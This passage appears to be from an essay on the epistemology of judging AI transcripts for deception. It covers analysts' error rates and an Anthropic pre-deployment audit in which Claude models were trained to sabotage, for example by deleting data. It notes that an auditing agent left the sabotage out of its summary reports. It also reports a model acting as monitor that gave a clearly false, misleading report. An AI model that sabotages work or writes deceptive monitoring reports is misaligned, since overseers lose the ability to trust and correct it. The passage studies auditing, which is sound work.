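An analyst who learns that she is wrong about one transcript in five need not stop trusting herself. The discovery weakens her justification only if she had reason to think she was more accurate than that. If she had reason to believe she was right 95 per cent of the time, her judgement of the flagged transcript would have supported a 64 per cent chance of deception. The discovery lowers that to 28 per cent, so it is a defeater. If she had assumed she was right only 60 per cent of the time, the same discovery would strengthen her justification.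 Even if she learned that she was no better than chance, she would lose only the support her judgement added to the alarm.

The error rate also has to be the analyst's own. A radiologist who learns that her profession wrongly flags 36 per cent of healthy women learns little about her own rate, because individual rates run from 15 to 66 per cent. An analyst who is usually right about customer-service transcripts may be much worse with code, so the generality problem applies to her as much as to her monitor.

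The analyst usually can't measure her error rate, because she has no way to check which transcripts were deceptive, but she can discover that it isn't very low. Suppose she judges 100 transcripts, judges them again a month later, and reverses herself on 20. If each transcript is either deceptive or honest, one of her two verdicts on each of those 20 must be wrong, so at least 20 of her 200 verdicts are mistaken, an error rate of at least 10 per cent. If she had believed herself almost infallible, this would be a defeater for that belief, and she could find it without knowing which transcripts were deceptive. Perfect consistency would be much less informative, since she could be making the same mistakes each time.

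### When an agent does the interpreting

No analyst can read everything that a company's models write, so companies increasingly have other models do it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested this approach at Anthropic. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, but not to hide it. An automated agent tested these models and two harmless ones in many invented situations. It scored and summarised each transcript and wrote an overall report on each model. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

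The researcher classified all five models correctly, and put the chance that each of the three saboteurs was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent. The agent's overall reports and average scores revealed only one of the three. The agent had nearly always noted the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but left it out of its overall reports on the other two saboteurs. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

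Averaging scores across transcripts can easily hide this sort of evidence. Suppose an agent scores 2,000 transcripts from 0 to 10 for bad behaviour, and the typical score is 3. If 20 transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10, the average rises only to 3.07. Averaging worked very well for the radiologists because it combined many opinions of the same image, which removes noise. Their individual first impressions were erratic, but the average of all 39 readers' ratings for each image hardly changed between the two rounds.

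Combining results can help automated investigators too. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, single investigators tended to fixate on their early hypotheses, and pooling many investigators' findings helped correct this. The benefit depends largely on whether the final summary keeps a finding that only one investigator made.

The saboteurs were easier to catch than a careful deceiver would be, and only one person took the test. Treutlein and colleagues also point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones, because all three saboteurs would then have stood out. So the experiment doesn't show that an audit will always need a person.

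It does show what someone gives up by reading only the verdict. She can no longer ask whether a transcript might be role-play, or notice that a strange edit disabled a safety check, because the agent has already selected what to report. She is like the analyst looking at 0.93, except that the instrument has also chosen the examples and ruled out other explanations. She needs reason to think it does these things well, and three saboteurs are too few to provide it. If an agent misses two out of three, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from about 9 to 99 per cent.

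Unlike a fuel gauge, an automated auditor might also have aims of its own. Anthropic uses existing models to help assess new ones, and a model trying to undermine the company could do so by writing a reassuring report. In the most worrying transcript the researcher found from a harmless model, the model was asked to act as a monitor and gave a clearly false and misleading report.
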